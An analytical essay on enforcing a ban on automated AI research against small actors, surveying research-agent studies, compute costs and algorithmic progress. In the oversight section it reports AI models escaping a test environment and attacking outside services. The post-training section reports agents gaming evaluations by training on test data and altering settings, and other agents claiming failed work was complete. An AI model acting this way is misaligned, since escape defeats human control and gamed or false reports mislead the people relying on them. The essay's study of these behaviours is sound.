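# Enforcing a ban on automated AI research against academics, open-source developers and individuals

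## What the ban would forbid and why small actors are a problem for it

Automated AI research is work in which AI agents propose, run and judge experiments meant to improve AI systems, with little human direction. The largest AI companies already give part of their research to their own models. Some people want governments to forbid this work because they fear it will lead to superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people at nearly every kind of intellectual work. A law can ban superintelligence itself or the work that might produce it. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would ban superintelligence permanently (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Representative Ro Khanna plans to ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist, according to *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026). Khanna's plan is a precursor-activity ban, which forbids an activity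 that the ban's supporters expect to lead to a dangerous result.

A ban on automated AI research would most obviously target a few very large companies, but a university group, a small firm or a person at home can attempt the same research with free software and a few chips. Whether a ban could reach these small actors, and whether it would need to, depends partly on how people build AI systems and what the work costs.

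### Training a model, and measuring the effort

A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a numerical strength, or weight, which is set by training. In the first stage, pre-training, the developer feeds the network billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the network's output is wrong. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. In post-training, the developer trains the model further on narrower data, or uses reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Finally, the developer adds scaffolding, software that gives the model tools, memory and a way to act on a computer.

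These stages differ greatly in cost. Someone who could never afford pre-training can still take a finished model, post-train it and write new scaffolding for it. According to the same report, recent gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use. Distillation, in which a "student" model learns from the outputs of a stronger "teacher", is also cheap, and some researchers have done it with as few as 1,000 examples. Because it needs a stronger teacher, it cannot directly improve the best models.

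The size of a training run is commonly measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer. As a rule of thumb, the total is six times the number of parameters (roughly, the model's weights) times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. *Agora* (2026) describes Pluralis-8B, a model that volunteers trained over the internet. The model has 8.6 billion parameters and learned from 500 billion tokens, so the run took about 6 × 8.6 billion × 500 billion, or 2.6 × 10²² FLOP.

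The unit for hardware is the H100-equivalent, the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a standard data-center chip. An H100 can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a well-run training job might reach 40 percent of that. On those assumptions, one H100 would need about two years for the Pluralis-8B run, and 64 would need twelve days.

### One cycle of a research agent

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, defines an agent as a system that observes, acts and repeats until some stopping condition. A model that answers one question and stops is therefore not an agent. The survey calls everything around the model the harness. An evaluator is whatever turns a piece of work into a score. A research-agent framework is a harness that lets a language model do research by editing code, launching experiments, reading the results and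 repeating the process.

Suppose the goal is to train a small language model as well as possible in a fixed time. The agent reads the training program and the log of earlier attempts. It edits the code to change, for example, how far the weights move at each step, and launches a short training run. The evaluator measures how well the new model predicts text it did not see in training. The agent keeps the edit if the score has improved and otherwise restores the old version, then tries another change. Karpathy (2026) published a free framework, *autoresearch*, that uses five-minute runs on one chip. At that rate, a person can write the instructions in the evening, leave the agent to run about a hundred experiments overnight, and read the log in the morning.

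This cycle can run without improving the agent itself. The same model edits the code on the first attempt and the hundredth, and the thing that improves is a recipe for training some other model. Recursive self-improvement needs a further step, in which the improved system does the next round of research. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* describes the outcome as a compounding feedback loop. Chen and colleagues make a similar distinction between bounded self-refinement, where the measure of success stays fixed and outside the system, and an open-ended process that also changes that measure. Nearly all the papers in their survey fall in the first category.

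### Why forbid the research and not only its result

In 1964 the computer scientist I. J. Good wrote that the first smarter-than-human machine would set off an "intelligence explosion". *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a July 2025 workshop of AI company staff, academics and policy experts, gives two reasons for concern about automated AI research that do not depend on such an explosion. As AI systems do more of the research, people understand and oversee less of it. And if progress speeds up, people have less time to notice a new danger and respond.

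Oversight is already imperfect. In July 2026, according to the think tank IFP, several copies of unreleased OpenAI models escaped a closed test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services. That month, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to help build the means to "pace" automated AI development.

Workshop participants disagreed about how fast the process would go. Those with strong views tended to expect either rapid progress to very advanced capabilities or a much earlier plateau. Toner and colleagues doubt that new data will settle the disagreement, because the two camps start from different assumptions about how AI research works. IFP cites a simple forecast by the research organisation METR in which AI performs over 99 percent of AI research tasks by 2032. It also notes that Epoch AI, which tracks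 AI progress, had seen no recent speed-up in general capabilities as of August 2026.

For someone who takes the fast scenario seriously, the problem with banning only superintelligence is that the authorities may not learn it exists until it is too late to act. Full automation is "unlikely to 'happen' in one recognizably discrete event", in the words of the Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026), and most of it will take place out of public view. A ban on automated AI research is meant to give the authorities grounds to act sooner.

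A second argument for a research ban has different consequences for small actors. It concerns algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that reach the same capability with less computation. If Anyone Builds It's *Why a research ban?*, a page that accompanies a book arguing for a halt to superintelligence, points to a single 2017 paper whose algorithm made it practical to train useful language models on specialised commercial chips. More breakthroughs of that kind could one day make dangerous training possible on consumer hardware. Any rule that relied on monitoring large clusters would then fail, and its replacement would have to be far more intrusive.

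The worry about oversight and speed concerns organisations with enough computing power to turn each discovery quickly into a stronger model. The worry about algorithms is that a published idea can itself be dangerous, and it matters much less who had the idea or what machine they used.

### Five actors

Small actors can start with a capable model that someone else built. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta and OpenAI have all released open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimated that the leading closed models were less than a year ahead of the leading open ones on prominent benchmarks. A hosting site can delete its copy of a model, which deters casual users, but nobody can recall the copies people have already downloaded. Users can also remove built-in safeguards far more easily than with a closed model.

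Five cases cover most of the people and organisations at issue. One is a professor with access to a university cluster. Stanford HAI's *Marlowe* describes Stanford's shared machine, which has 248 H100 chips. That is a large cluster for a university, but Stanford HAI's *Marlowe Enables Next-Gen AI and Data-Driven Discovery at Scale* reports that it serves more than 190 research groups, or between one and two chips per group if all of them used it at once. Most academics have less to draw on. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four graphics chips at a time and 85 percent had no budget for cloud computing.

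A start-up that rents 64 chips from a cloud company can do more than the professor, at least while its money lasts. It can run many small experiments at once or one medium-sized training run. Unlike the third actor, it also has a supplier that keeps the start-up's name and payment details on file.

That third actor is a hobbyist with one graphics card at home. The card is slower than an H100 and has less memory, so the models trained on it will be small. But the agent does not have to run on that card. The hobbyist can pay for access to a commercial model to do the proposing and editing, and use the card only for the experiments.

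The fourth is an online collective whose members pool their machines. The open run for Pluralis-8B lasted 40 days and used 330 contributor nodes, mostly consumer graphics cards. *Covenant-72B* (2026) reports a run with open participation that produced a 72-billion-parameter model over ordinary internet links. Such a project has no single site to inspect, and its members come and go. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* found that the largest earlier effort of this sort had used about a thousand times less computation than frontier training.

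The last is a large company that trains powerful models on thousands of chips and publishes the weights. A ban on large developers would apply to it directly if it is based in a country that has adopted one. It belongs on this list because the other four depend on what it releases.

The largest developers have far more computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used about 1.74 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's superintelligence group just under a million and SpaceXAI 615,000. The margins of error are wide, especially for DeepMind, but OpenAI had roughly 27,000 times the capacity of the start-up with 64 chips.

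### The argument that the ban is unenforceable

The case against the ban, in its full form, has four premises:

1. Small actors can do automated AI research with public tools.
2. What they find matters for progress toward superintelligence.
3. The law cannot define the activity, or spot it, at small scale.
4. No acceptable means would stop it.

Together, these four premises imply that a ban would leave open a way to reach the result it is meant to prevent. The argument needs all four. If small actors could not do the work, or if their findings did not help bring about that result, the authorities could ignore them. If the law could recognise the work and stop it without imposing an unacceptable burden, the ban would be enforceable.

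The first premise rests on open weights, free frameworks and cheap experiments. Whether it holds depends largely on what "do" means. Running the research cycle overnight is easy, but finding something that other researchers would want to use is harder.

On the second point, the most readily available evidence is mixed. Allen and Taufer note that industry produced nearly 90 percent of notable AI models in 2024 and that Epoch AI identified none from academia. They also say that academics, who are short of hardware, have often developed ideas that later scale. But some methods are scale-dependent innovations, whose benefit grows with the amount of computation used. An experiment on four chips may miss such a method or make it look like a failure.

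The third premise starts from how ordinary the activity looks, since machine-learning students routinely edit training programs, run them and compare scores. Toner and colleagues apply the term "automated AI R&D" to any use of AI that accelerates AI research, and they deliberately do not draw a clean line between AI that assists researchers and AI that replaces them. That definition works well enough for a workshop report, but a statute that broad would cover a student using a coding assistant. Lawmakers could instead set a compute threshold, an amount of computation or hardware above which a duty or prohibition applies. Most small actors would then fall below it.

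The fourth premise concerns both the means of enforcement and what a free society will tolerate. Regulators usually look for a supplier or intermediary, such as a cloud company, through which one rule can reach many users. Most of these intermediaries have no control over a hobbyist's graphics card or model weights that have already been downloaded. That leaves regulators to put pressure on people and on publication. For instance, Article IX of the draft treaty in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would allow monitoring of the employment and whereabouts of researchers who had worked on restricted topics.

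*If Anyone Builds It*, which supports a ban, concedes that no law can stop scientists from thinking about better algorithms in private, and that some might share results underground. It argues that a ban on publishing new algorithms would still deter "perhaps 99.9 percent of people and nearly all corporations", and that police and intelligence agencies could deal with the rest, but it offers no evidence for the figure. Some of the people a ban would bind also reject its purpose. Jeremy Howard, a machine learning researcher and teacher quoted by Willison (2026), thinks society should open up and democratise recursive self-improvement as far as possible rather than try to slow it.

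### The main reply

Another answer is that restricting the large developers may be enough, even if the law leaves hobbyists and everyone else alone. IFP's version of pacing, for example, would set thresholds for the riskiest automated research and, when a frontier company crosses one, steer its chips and staff toward safety work or toward wider use of existing models.

One can reply mainly by denying the second premise. This reply can accept that small actors will run research agents and that some will find useful things. But someone would still have to apply a better training method at scale to produce a superintelligent system. If the only organisations with enough chips to do that are under the ban, the method will go unused or be used only in models too small to be dangerous. The concentration of hardware gives this some support. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* finds that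 five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025.

Companies don't always own the chips they use, though, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of theirs. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* points out that much of the world's computing capacity is outside the top laboratories. A ban that named only today's leading developers would leave those chips open to a newcomer, so the rule would have to cover anyone using large amounts of computing power.

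The reply also depends on how much computation superintelligence would take, which nobody knows, and on how quickly algorithmic progress would reduce that amount if small actors kept publishing. If it fell to what a start-up can rent, a start-up would pose the same problem for the ban as a large developer. Someone who wants a permanent ban has to worry about this happening eventually, but someone who wants ten years to make AI safer only has to show that it would not happen within that time.

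## What small actors can already automate

The first premise is that small actors can do automated AI research with public tools. "Research" here can mean tuning a known recipe, by changing settings and familiar components one after another until a score improves, or finding a new method that nobody has published and that other researchers would want to use. Both take patience and a reliable score, but finding a method also takes judgment about which question to ask, what evidence would settle it and when to give up on an approach. Several small teams left agents running for days or weeks in 2026, and the results were mostly tuning, with very little invention.

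### Seven hundred experiments in two days

Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who now works independently, released *autoresearch* in March 2026. According to *'The Karpathy Loop'* (Kahn, 2026), its AI agent may edit only one file, and the model and its training process fit into 630 lines of code. A plain-text file tells the agent what to try, what to leave alone and when to stop. The agent then repeats the cycle from the previous section, editing the file, training for five minutes and keeping the change only if the score improves. Because every run lasts equally long, a change that makes the model better but slows its training is kept only if the score still improves within the five minutes.

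Karpathy left the agent alone for two days, and it ran about 700 experiments and found 20 changes that helped. (Only 576 five-minute runs fit in two days, so some experiments probably ended early or ran in parallel.) He then applied all 20 changes to a larger but still fairly small model, which trained 11 percent faster. This second step matters because an agent that optimizes one score on one tiny model can easily find changes that don't work elsewhere.

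Other people could use the method too. Tobias Lütke, the head of Shopify, ran it overnight on company data and reported a 19 percent gain after 37 experiments. He did not say how well tuned the model was beforehand, and a poorly tuned model is easy to improve.

Some critics told Karpathy that he had rediscovered AutoML, a family of techniques that Google, Microsoft and others have used for years to search automatically for better model designs and settings. He answered that the older searches were far weaker because they could not write arbitrary code, learn from earlier experiments or look things up on the internet. The overall procedure is old, as the critics said, but a language model is better than random variation at choosing what to try next.

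The framework does not include a model to drive the agent, so the user has to supply one. A company that sells access to its model can close the user's account, but nobody can take back an open-weight model that the user has already downloaded. It therefore matters a good deal for a ban which kind of model each of the longer studies used.

### Weeks of research on shared machines

Safdar and Saadeldin of University College Dublin had one agent work on a design problem in image recognition for about ten weeks (*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, 2026). Most modern image networks use attention, a mechanism that weighs different parts of a picture against each other. The agent had to design a network that compares its internal features instead. The researchers chose this problem partly because it is unusual, so the agent could not simply copy a standard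 design.

The agent submitted one experiment at a time to a shared university cluster, kept the change if accuracy rose, and logged each result in a file that it reread at the start of every session. It tested about a hundred ideas over ten weeks, using roughly 2,400 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour). That is an average of between one and two chips in constant use, about what each research group would get if they all used Stanford's Marlowe at once.

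Accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard test of sorting small pictures into ten categories, rose from 69.7 to 96.6 percent. About four-fifths of the gain came from the agent's first change, which added a feedforward layer, a standard part of this type of network. The next twelve experiments brought smaller improvements, but only six of the 29 ideas after that helped, by an average of 0.17 percentage points each.

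Progress resumed after the two researchers gave the agent access to published papers and more freedom to change the code, and told it to ground each idea in earlier work. They made these changes together, so nobody can tell which one helped. Later, on the much larger ImageNet dataset, two of the agent's 18 ideas improved accuracy, raising it from 77.65 to 77.91 percent. By then the agent would write in its log that it should switch to a fundamentally different design, then propose another small variation on the current one on the next turn.

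Safdar and Saadeldin conclude that the agent selected and adapted ideas from the literature rather than inventing its own. They blame much of its caution on the rule that it keep only changes that raise the score, which prevented it from returning to an earlier design or combining two ideas that had each failed alone. That explanation is plausible but untested, because they ran one agent once, on one problem, with no human researcher for comparison. They also spent an hour or two a day watching for breakdowns while the project was active. The agent ran on a commercial-grade model, which they do not name, through a provider that could have stopped the project and whose usage limits sometimes interrupted it.

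*Deep Researcher Agent* (Zhang, 2026) describes a cheaper arrangement at the University of Tokyo. Zhang notes that an agent has nothing useful to do while a model is training, yet many systems keep calling it to check on progress, which adds a fee each time. In Zhang's framework, ordinary software checks every 15 minutes whether the training program is still running, and calls the language model only when it stops. Zhang reports average model fees of eight cents a day, although the costs listed for the separate phases add up to 16 cents. Both figures are trivial next to the cost of the chips.

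The framework ran for more than 30 days on four servers, each with its own project, and completed over 500 rounds of experiments. A person intervened every three to five days, mostly to change the general direction. In the best project, the agent improved its target measure by 52 percent over more than 200 experiments, with most of the gain in the first 50. Zhang does not identify the measure or compare the agent with a person or a simpler search program, so the 52 percent is weak evidence of the quality of the research. The study is better evidence of what such work costs and how long agents can keep running. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet, a paid service from Anthropic, and the framework's code is free to download.

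### Turning a raw model into a useful one

Two more ambitious projects automated post-training. Both started from Qwen3-4B-Base, an open-weight model with four billion parameters that had only been pre-trained. Its developer, Alibaba, has also published post-trained versions, which show what a professional team achieved with the same base model.

In *RSI-Master* (Du, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a group led from Shanghai Jiao Tong University gave its agents one H100 chip and 12 hours per run. One agent plans the research and assigns tasks, "workers" run the experiments, and "reviewers" check the workers' conclusions against the original records before the planner decides what to do next. On seven tests covering mathematics, coding, medical questions and other skills, RSI-Master raised the raw model's average score from 28.1 points to 54.5, compared with between 31 and 47 for five other agent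 systems and 66.5 for Alibaba's finished version. In a larger run on eight of Nvidia's less powerful H20 chips, the agents post-trained a 35-billion-parameter model that beat Alibaba's version on one coding test, 41.2 to 37.4, but scored lower on several others.

All these agents, including the competing ones, ran on Kimi-K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. RSI-Master's code is also public. RSI-Master is therefore the best evidence that a small actor can automate a real part of AI development without an American AI company's permission.

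A hobbyist who lets an agent run unattended and without restrictions may also get a high score without a better model, because the agent may cheat. Du and colleagues checked every experiment the agents submitted for cheating, such as altered test settings or training on the test questions. They found it in 33 percent of submissions made with OpenAI's Codex, a widely used harness, and in 8 percent of those made with Anthropic's Claude Code. In one case, an agent submitted a blend of its own model and Alibaba's finished one. RSI-Master allows only a fixed list of operations on data, training and testing, and they found no cheating in its submissions. Adding the same restrictions to Codex reduced the rate to about 11 percent.

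Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), a team mostly from the Chinese technology company ByteDance, went further with more hardware. In *Athanor*, they ran four agents for 104 hours, each with eight chips, and gave them a one-sentence goal of raising the model's score as high as possible. The agents had to produce a single model that was good at six things, which is harder than training a specialist for each. They could not have a stronger model as a teacher, though much of the public data they used came from stronger models. The researchers kept a second set of tests hidden from the agents to check that the improvement was real.

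The agents' model matched one of Alibaba's finished versions on average. It scored 67.3 on the visible tests against 66.5, and 48.2 on the hidden ones against 47.9, differences well within the margin of error. It was better at multi-step tasks and clearly worse at logic and mathematics. Another of Alibaba's versions, which the company trained to reason at length, scored much higher, at 80.5 and 63.0.

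Zhou and colleagues put the total cost at about $11,800, of which only $1,074 paid for the agents. The rest is chip rental, priced at $3.49 an hour, the median across 41 cloud providers. Returns fell quickly. The best score on the visible tests passed 50 after $1,100 and 60 after $2,400, and the last six points cost about $8,000. A start-up with 64 chips could run two such projects at once. At the same hourly price, the ten weeks in Dublin would have cost at most about $8,400, and a 12-hour run of RSI-Master on one H100 would cost about $42 plus model fees. On the assumptions used earlier for Pluralis-8B, the Athanor project took about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, a sixth of what it took to train that model and far below current legal thresholds.

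Athanor's agents ran on Claude Opus 5.5, a paid service. RSI-Master scored lower, but the difference is a poor measure of a closed model's advantage because the ByteDance team used over 3,000 GPU-hours and the tests were different.

According to the project's records, all four agents had chosen the same public collection of worked solutions as their main training data within an hour. They trained models on it, applied reinforcement learning, averaged the weights of one another's models, and finally trained on the merged model's best answers. Each step used an already known method.

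The closest any agent came to an invention was fixing a fault in its model, which kept falling into loops of repeated text when it always chose the most likely next word, as the tests usually required. Reinforcement learning did not fix this because it trained on answers generated with some randomness, which rarely looped. The agent therefore switched off the randomness for a quarter of the training answers. Together with a new set of practice problems, this change raised its score from 49.7 to 57.3, and other agents on the team adopted the idea. The agent diagnosed the fault well, as a good engineer might have, but its fix falls well short of a new way to train models.

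### Open research questions

All the successes so far depended on a score that a computer could calculate. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent on research that has no such score. The researchers took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public, and asked the agent to write its own paper on each. It had six days, $3,000 for model fees, further credit for chips and full access to the web. Each original paper's human authors, who had spent months on the same question, then graded the agent's version as they would a conference submission.

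The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, a paid model, and did all the engineering without help. They set up the machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced two complete papers. The graders rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of two and one out of six.

The agents began well, with ideas close to those of the human authors. But they tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets, took the failures as conclusive and gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours. Automatic reviewing tools pointed out many of the flaws that human graders later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats to the text instead of redesigning the experiments. They also stopped with most of their money unspent, having used $1,130 and $1,235, according to *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* (Buntz, 2026).

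Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that a machine had written the submissions and may have preferred their own approach. Some of the study's leaders disclosed that they had publicly doubted that self-improving AI is imminent. To check whether the software around the model was to blame for the weaknesses, the team repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in its own harness. It spent the full $3,000 in just over two days and showed nearly all the same weaknesses.

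Newer models do better, but the basic difficulty remains. For *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked ten scientists, nearly all from US national laboratories, for unpublished follow-ups to their own work and the conditions a good paper would have to meet. The scientists supplied 15 problems, mostly in physics, chemistry, materials science and quantum computing, with a few in machine learning. Nine models each attempted all 15, with up to eight H200 chips and no time limit. None of the 135 papers met every condition.

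That result sounds worse than it is, because one missing log file was enough to fail a paper and 128 papers lacked some required file or record. The individual conditions are more informative: Claude Opus 4.8, the model from the six-day study, met 60 percent of the scientists' conditions for the research, and the newer GPT-6 Astra met 84 percent. GPT-6 Astra also passed every honesty check on 11 of its 15 papers, while Opus 4.8 did so on none. Still, 83 of the 135 papers missed the scientific targets. Lee and colleagues read 64 of the runs and found that agents had been too easily satisfied with their own work in 58 and had written up a known shortcoming instead of fixing it in 34.

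An agent's own report of success is no substitute for an expert's reading of the work. The survey *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a study in which 641 of 849 failed Claude Code runs still ended with a message that the work was complete. *MLReplicate* (Gaddipati, Muhammed and colleagues, 2026) tested six research systems built mainly on models from 2024 and 2025, and expert reviewers found fabricated or unsupported claims in 59 percent of their evaluations.

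There is some evidence on the other side. Kirgis and colleagues list two systems whose papers passed blind review in 2025. A paper by the company Sakana's system was accepted at a workshop, and one by the start-up Intology's system, with human help in preparing the manuscript, was accepted at a major language-processing conference. Kirgis and colleagues think these acceptances prove little, because when NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions, it found that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second review. A developer can also submit many papers and mention only the one that succeeds. These are fair reasons for doubt, although they do not show that the two papers were bad.

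On this evidence, the first premise is true of tuning, which an academic group, a start-up or a hobbyist with $50 and some skill can automate now. The premise is also true of combining known post-training methods, at least for small models. It is unproven for new methods, but that offers a ban's supporters little reassurance, because results improved quickly in 2026 and none of these tests covers the newest models working with the best software.

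A researcher with a promising idea can also supply the judgment and leave the engineering to the agent, which already does it well. Du and colleagues tried a version of this once, when an expert gave RSI-Master advice partway through a run on competition mathematics. Its score rose from 23.3 to 26.7 percent, or one more correct answer on a 30-question test. That is far too little to judge by, and none of these studies measured how much a capable person gains from working with an agent in this way.

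### How far open-weight models lag behind

If open-weight models were useless as researchers, the companies that sell access to closed ones could enforce much of a ban by refusing service. In early 2026, they nearly were. *PostTrainBench* (March 2026) reports how well agents working on their own could post-train small models. With the same open-source harness, the closed models Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 17.3 and 14.9, while the open-weight models GLM-4.7, MiniMax M2.1 and Kimi K2 Thinking scored between 7.2 and 9.3. The open-weight scores were around or below what the small models achieved with no further training. The versions of the small models post-trained by their own developers averaged 51.1.

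RSI-Master used the same seven tests later in the year. Its agent, which ran on Kimi-K3, nearly doubled the score of the one small model it started with. PostTrainBench used several starting models, so the scores are not directly comparable. But an open-weight agent that usually achieved nothing in March could do useful work by the autumn.

The most recent comparison on research tasks is by Lee and colleagues, from October. The three open-weight models in it, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3, met between 44 and 53 percent of the scientists' conditions, while the six closed models met between 60 and 84 percent. None of the 45 papers from open-weight models passed all the honesty checks, but neither did any paper from three of the closed models. The exact size of the gap is uncertain because GPT-6 Astra, which came first, also did the grading. Few of the problems concern AI, so the study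 measures the ability to do AI research only indirectly.

The gap looks much smaller on general tests. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* gives scores of 57 for Kimi K3, 59 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60 for Claude Fable 5 on an index of nine evaluations by the testing company Artificial Analysis. In the study by Lee and colleagues, the same three models met 53, 75 and 71 percent of the conditions. An open-weight model that has almost caught up on shorter tasks can evidently remain well behind on long projects with no fixed answer. Since then, OpenAI and Anthropic have released stronger models, including the two that scored highest in October.

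Companies can already restrict this kind of use without a ban. Anthropic deliberately limits what Claude Fable 5 will do on frontier AI research, so Kirgis and colleagues could not test it fully, as Buntz reports. A small actor who wants the strongest available research agent therefore needs a company's consent. One who only wants to tune a training recipe can use Kimi-K3 without that consent, but still needs somewhere to run it. A professor or a start-up may have access to large enough servers. A hobbyist with a single graphics card would have to rent servers, pay a hosting company or use a smaller, weaker model.

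## Whether small-scale research advances the frontier

A professor, a start-up or a hobbyist can leave an agent to tune a training recipe, but that matters to the ban only if the findings help bring about superintelligence. This could happen if a small actor used its own discoveries and chips to build a dangerous system, or if it published a method that someone with far more chips then used.

Small actors' lack of computing power makes them less likely to build a frontier system themselves, but it offers much less reassurance about what they publish, because readers with more computing power can use their findings. Those readers might not even break the law, since a ban on automated AI research, read literally, leaves a large developer free to train models and read papers. If a hobbyist's agent finds a better way to train models and the hobbyist posts it online, the developer can adopt it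 without running any research agents of its own. Lawmakers could forbid that too, but they would then be regulating the use of published ideas.

### What it cost to find the methods now in use

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much compute researchers used to develop published methods. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose leaders wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He listed 36 pre-training methods used in Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3, two open-weight models from 2024, including methods carried over from the companies' earlier models. For each method, he estimated the total FLOP of the experiments in the original paper and, where he could, the hardware capacity, meaning the number of operations per second that all the researchers' chips could perform together. The two can differ greatly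 because a researcher testing a way to split a model across a thousand chips needs all thousand but may have to run them only briefly.

The table converts some of Barnett's FLOP figures into time on present-day chips, on the same assumptions as for Pluralis-8B.

| Method | Year | FLOP | On one H100 | On 64 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW, a rule for adjusting weights | 2017 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 12 hours | 11 minutes |
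| Transformer, the design behind most language models | 2017 | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ | 28 hours | 26 minutes |
| Rotary position embedding, a way to represent word order | 2021 | 9.6 × 10¹⁹ | 3 days | 1 hour |
| FlashAttention, a faster way to compute attention | 2022 | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 18 days | 7 hours |
| Chinchilla scaling laws, a rule for dividing computation between model size and data | 2022 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 8 years | 7 weeks |
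| Multi-head latent attention, a form of attention that needs less memory | 2024 | 1.6 × 10²³ | 12 years | 10 weeks |
| Multi-token prediction, which trains a model to predict several tokens at once | 2024 | 3.9 × 10²³ | 31 years | 6 months |

Barnett found that capping computation at the amount used to train GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, would have ruled out only about half of the 36 methods, as would limiting hardware to eight H100s. By the figures in his catalogue, 21 of the methods took less than 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, which eight H100s could supply in about a week. A start-up or a well-equipped university group could easily afford that.

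Nine of the 36 needed a negligible amount of computation, but many of these would still be hard for hobbyists to develop. Most are ways of spreading a training run over many chips. Five of the nine needed hardware equal to at least 16 H100s, and the most demanding used the equivalent of about 480.

Academics produced only seven of the 36 methods, but those seven include AdamW, FlashAttention and byte-pair encoding, a common way of splitting text into tokens. Large developers evidently adopt methods that university researchers publish. The catalogue does not separate small companies from large ones, so it cannot show how much start-ups contributed.

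The computation needed to find a new method has risen quickly. Excluding the nine methods that needed almost none, the FLOP used to find each method grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year, and the hardware capacity used grew by a factor of about 2.1. Computing power per dollar grew by a factor of only about 1.3 a year, so researchers were also spending more. If the trends continue to 2028, the median method will take about 10²⁴ FLOP and 1,000 H100s. The start-up with 64 chips would need 15 months to do that much computation.

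Seven of the catalogue's eight newest methods, all dated 2024, took more than 6 × 10²² FLOP, or at least a month on 64 H100s. But all except one of the eight came from DeepSeek or Meta, and Barnett warns that developers are more likely to cite their own work. A low-compute method that an outsider published in 2024 would also have had little time to reach a model released that year. The 2024 entries therefore probably make the rise look steeper than it was.

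Barnett counted only experiments that reached a paper, and failed attempts may use far more computation than successful ones. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that OpenAI used only a tenth of its research computation in 2024 for final training runs and the rest for experiments. The estimate doesn't show how many experiments failed, but it makes it plausible that Barnett missed a large amount of computation. His result would be weaker but still hold if every method had taken ten times the computation he found. In that case, 15 of the 36 methods would remain under 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, down from 21, counting the nine negligible ones as still negligible.

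He also left out the later work of checking that a method still helps in a large model, which can cost much more than the original experiments. This omission matters less for a small actor who only wants to publish, since the company that adopts the method can do the checking. But it matters a great deal for estimating how many small-scale discoveries prove useful.

The catalogue may make small actors look weaker than they are. It excludes post-training, which has generally used less computation than pre-training and which small teams have already partly automated. Researchers with plenty of chips also have little reason to economise, so they may have used far more computation than they needed. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that governments would have to combine them with other measures, such as legal ones.

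### What the methods are worth at different scales

A simple count of methods gives the Transformer the same weight as a minor convenience. Researchers usually measure a method's value by its compute-equivalent gain. If the old method reaches some level of performance with C FLOP, and the new one reaches the same level with C / f(C) FLOP, then the gain is f(C). A gain of 10 means that the new method needs a tenth of the computation. Earlier work mostly treated the gain as a single number, but it can change with C.

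Two hypothetical methods show why that matters. Suppose that training a model the old way takes 10¹⁸ FLOP, about 40 minutes on one H100. Method A has a gain of 3 at every scale, so it needs a third of that compute. Method B has a gain of only 2 at this scale, but its gain doubles whenever C grows a hundredfold, reaching 32 at 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly the scale of a frontier training run. To match an old-style run of 10²⁶ FLOP, a company would need 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP with A and only 3.1 × 10²⁴ with B. But a hobbyist who compares the two in 40-minute runs will choose A and discard B.

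Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out how much past progress resembled Method B. They started from an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made language-model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models, changed one component at a time, and measured how much computation each version needed to reach the same score.

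Most of the changes gave a gain of less than a factor of two. Together, the tested improvements gave a gain of a factor of 7.9 over an LSTM, the kind of network that the Transformer replaced. Multiplying the separate gains would give 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. For progress it did not test, the paper used estimates from other research: a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts designs, in which only part of the network handles each token, 3 for better data, and 1.6 for better ways of cutting up text. The product, 7.9 × 2 × 3 × 1.6, is about 76, and 22,000 is nearly 300 times as large.

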